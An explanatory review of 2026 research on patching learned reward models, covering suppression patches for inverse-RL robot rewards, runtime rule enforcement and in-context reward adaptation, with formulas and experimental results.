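Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue for keeping the reward as a separate object that developers can inspect, repair and reuse. If a policy's weights contain its safety training, correcting a mistake usually means retraining the policy, and developers must repeat the work for each new model. They propose a maintenance process called the Alignment Flywheel, in which people or programs search for faults, confirm them, prepare repairs and run regression tests before accepting a change. A second paper, *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026), adds version numbers, signed updates and a way to roll updates back to this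 process.

The same researchers apply the process to robot rewards in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026). Their base reward comes from a model that learned to compress and reconstruct states from demonstrations. It gives a high reward to states that it can reconstruct well, which sometimes include states unlike any in the demonstrations. The patching procedure has five steps:

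1. Search for states that receive a high reward but break a rule. The search looks more closely around known faults and less in areas it has already covered.
2. Verify that each state really breaks the rule.
3. Place a suppression patch, which lowers the reward around that state.
4. Check the patch against the protected demonstration states, none of which may lose any reward.
5. If a protected state would lose reward, narrow the patch and check again. Reject it if it still fails at the minimum width.

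The patched reward is

r_new(s) = clip(r_old(s) − λ · S(s)),

S(s) = min(1, Σ_e α_e(s) · Σ_j η_j · exp(−‖z_e(s) − c_j‖² / (2σ_j²))).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The state whose reward is being calculated |
| clip | Keeps the result between 0 and the maximum reward |
| S(s) | Total suppression at s, capped at 1 |
| λ | Overall strength of suppression |
| e | One of the small networks, called experts, that make up the base model |
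| α_e(s) | Weight of expert e for this state |
| z_e(s) | Expert e's compressed description of the state |
| j | One of the patches that belong to expert e |
| c_j, σ_j, η_j | Center, width and strength of patch j |

For example, a model might have one expert and one patch with λ = 1, η = 0.8 and σ = 0.5. The old reward is 0.9 everywhere.

| Distance from the patch's center | New reward |
|---|---|
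| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 |
| 1.0 | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.89 |
| 2.0 | 0.90 |

A Gaussian curve never quite reaches zero, so in theory every patch would slightly lower the reward of every protected state. The software therefore treats values of the exponential below 0.001 as zero, so each patch reaches about 3.72 times its width. In the example, a protected state at a distance of 1.0 would lose 0.11 in reward, and the procedure would have to narrow the patch to a width below about 0.27 to prevent this. If the minimum width were 0.3, the procedure would reject the patch and leave the fault in place.

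Distance here is measured between compressed descriptions. If the compression discards a detail that a rule depends on, a permitted state and a forbidden one can have the same description, and no patch can separate them. But patches are more local than a low-rank addition, which acts on every input. A developer can also remove one patch without affecting the others.

Malomgré and Simoens first tested a simpler version on a reward without training a policy. They divided a three-dimensional space into 8,000 cells, of which 4,927 wrongly received reward and 783 lay near the demonstrated path. After 12 rounds of patching, no faulty cells remained and all 783 cells near the path were intact. Patches of a fixed width also preserved those 783 cells but had not removed all the faults after 25 rounds. The researchers checked only the sampled points, so the reward may have changed elsewhere near the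 path.

### Adding four rules

Malomgré and Simoens then used patches to add rules that were absent from the demonstrations. Eight simulated four-legged robots walked through corridors in both directions. Under the new rules, the robots were supposed to stay away from walls, stay near the demonstrated route, keep to the right, and keep their distance from one another. The demonstrations showed no lane preference, with 50.6% of corridor states on the right.

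The patches changed the reward as intended. Among states that still received reward, the share too close to a wall fell from 18.9% to 6.0%, and the right side of a corridor earned 5.71 times as much reward as the left. The policies' share of time in the correct lane rose from 50% to 98%, and their collisions fell from 1.90 to 0.27 per agent. A separate breakdown by rule shows a similar rise in lane keeping, from 55% to 96%. The comparison policies had the same patches with their strength set to zero, so the suppression caused the difference.

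But some of these gains came with worse performance on the original task. When the lane rule was strong enough to produce 96% compliance, none of the training runs reached a 50% success rate. The rules about walls, routes and lanes all slowed learning more as their strength increased. But moderate enforcement of the distance rule raised success from 82% to 90%, perhaps because robots that collide less are easier for the others to predict.

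### Checking the rule at every step instead

Runtime enforcement checks a rule while the system runs, without building it into the reward in advance. In these experiments, the check lowered the reward at every step that broke the rule. The policy could still break the rule, so this enforcement was weaker than a safety system that blocks forbidden actions.

At 0.60 collisions per robot, patches gave a task throughput of 3.62, compared with 3.29 for a graded runtime penalty and 2.87 for a strict one. The strict penalty had the fewest collisions, 0.21 per robot, with a throughput of 1.87. The lowest collision rate with patches was 0.27 per robot, with a throughput of 2.27. Malomgré and Simoens suggest that patches interfere less with the task because they act only around confirmed faults, but did not test this explanation separately.

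The results differed when the new rules conflicted with the old behavior. In the sparse Ant task, a simulated robot earns 10 points for each checkpoint it passes. The new rules limited its speed, tilt and hip movement, but about 78% of the training states already broke at least one of them. Fast, tilted movement could also earn points.

| Method | Return | Steps that broke a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No patches | 2.89 | 88.4% |
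| Patches | 5.22 | 80.2% |
| Strict runtime penalty | 0.20 | 1.9% |
| Graded runtime penalty | 1.72 | 1.6% |

The patches barely made the robot more compliant, although its return rose. Under the strict penalty, it obeyed the rules mainly by hardly moving. The graded penalty led to slightly better compliance and a much higher return, but that return was still 40% below the original.

These results are preliminary. Most runs covered only about 480,000 to 490,000 of the planned million steps, and Malomgré and Simoens report averages over five runs without a measure of variation. The increase in return could therefore be partly due to chance. The robots also began training near demonstrated states, which should have made the task easier.

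In a related test, the patches substantially lowered the reward of only 21.4% of 22,810 demonstration states that broke a similar set of rules, which helps explain why they did so little. They left the reward of 3,784 rule-abiding states virtually unchanged. The points for completing the task also outweighed much of the reduction. Protecting the reward of every demonstration would have made matters worse, because many demonstrations showed the behavior that the new rules prohibited. Malomgré and Simoens therefore treated these patches separately and allowed them to lower the reward of demonstrations that broke a rule.

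When a rule is quick to check, such as a speed limit, checking it at every step is simpler and usually more effective than using patches. Patches could be more useful when a check is slow. One image-analysis system took almost six seconds per frame, while applying 800 patches took less than half a millisecond. A human reviewer could also judge a state once, and a patch could apply that judgment many times. But all the experiments used quick, automatic checks, so this advantage remains untested.

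A runtime check can also block an output without changing the reward or the policy. Malomgré and Simoens demonstrated this with 15 simulated patient messages. At first the system allowed six replies and referred nine cases to a person. After two updates to its checks, it allowed nine and blocked six. The program that wrote the replies did not change. The test reused the same 15 cases, so it shows that the process runs but not how well it would handle new messages.

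### What the protected states leave open

The check is strict but covers only the listed demonstration states. In a swimming task, one patch setting reduced the robot's return from 342 to 36, although the procedure was supposed to preserve the reward of every demonstration. A robot that had never received the learned reward scored 78, and another patch setting scored 341. Malomgré and Simoens attribute the drop to 36 to too many patches near the edge of the demonstrated range, which left the robot with too little reward to learn from. Their main comparison uses the best-performing setting for each task, so its results are probably better than a developer would get on a first attempt.

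The policy's behavior in a protected state can change even if the reward there does not. Suppose a demonstrated route passes through three states worth 0.8 each, for a total of 2.4, but only the first and last are on the protected list. A patch lowers the middle one to 0.1, so the route is now worth 1.7. If another route is worth 1.8, the robot will switch to it, even though the rewards in both protected states are unchanged. Protecting more states along the route and testing which route the trained policy takes would both help.

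Small losses can also build up in states outside the list. In the earlier example, a patch took 0.11 from a state two widths from its center. Eight such patches around an unprotected state would reduce its reward from 0.9 to about 0.03. The experiments used up to about 1,000 patches on one reward, but they didn't test a long series of updates in which new rules are added after policies have adapted to the old ones. Speed is unlikely to be the obstacle, because in a separate timing test with a million patches, finding the relevant ones and calculating their effect took 15 milliseconds for 1,000 states.

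Suppression patches can only lower the reward. That works for a rule such as keeping right, because lowering the reward on the left makes the right side relatively better. But it can't encourage a useful new behavior that the old reward model doesn't reward. PBRR can raise rewards as well as lower them, although its third loss term favors lowering. A developer adding a positive concept, such as asking a helpful question, would need a correction that can raise rewards, along with stronger protection for the old verdicts than PBRR provides.

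### Supplying new preferences as input

Another way to keep the old weights unchanged is to give the reward model examples of the new preferences along with the case it has to judge. Removing the examples restores the old behavior exactly. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) trained models to infer a person's preferences from a few earlier choices.

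Choices alone did not work well for people whose preferences differed from those in training. On artificial data, a small GPT-2 model predicted 92.5% of choices correctly for familiar kinds of people but only 69.4% for unfamiliar ones. Adding the time each person took to choose raised accuracy to 87.5% for unfamiliar people and lowered it slightly, to 90.5%, for familiar ones. Response time helps because people tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference. In data from 42 people choosing between foods, it raised accuracy for unfamiliar people from 63.1% to 70.5% when the model saw 16 examples.

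Sun and colleagues also prove that a simplified transformer can't always learn new preferences from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. The proof doesn't rule out success by more complex models, because people choose more consistently when they have a strong preference, so many choices together reveal how strong it is.

These experiments measured how well a model learned new preferences. They didn't test whether it kept its other judgments while the examples were present. It might not, even with unchanged weights, because the examples can affect the score of any answer. A developer would have to run the regression tests with the examples included, and repeat them whenever the examples changed.
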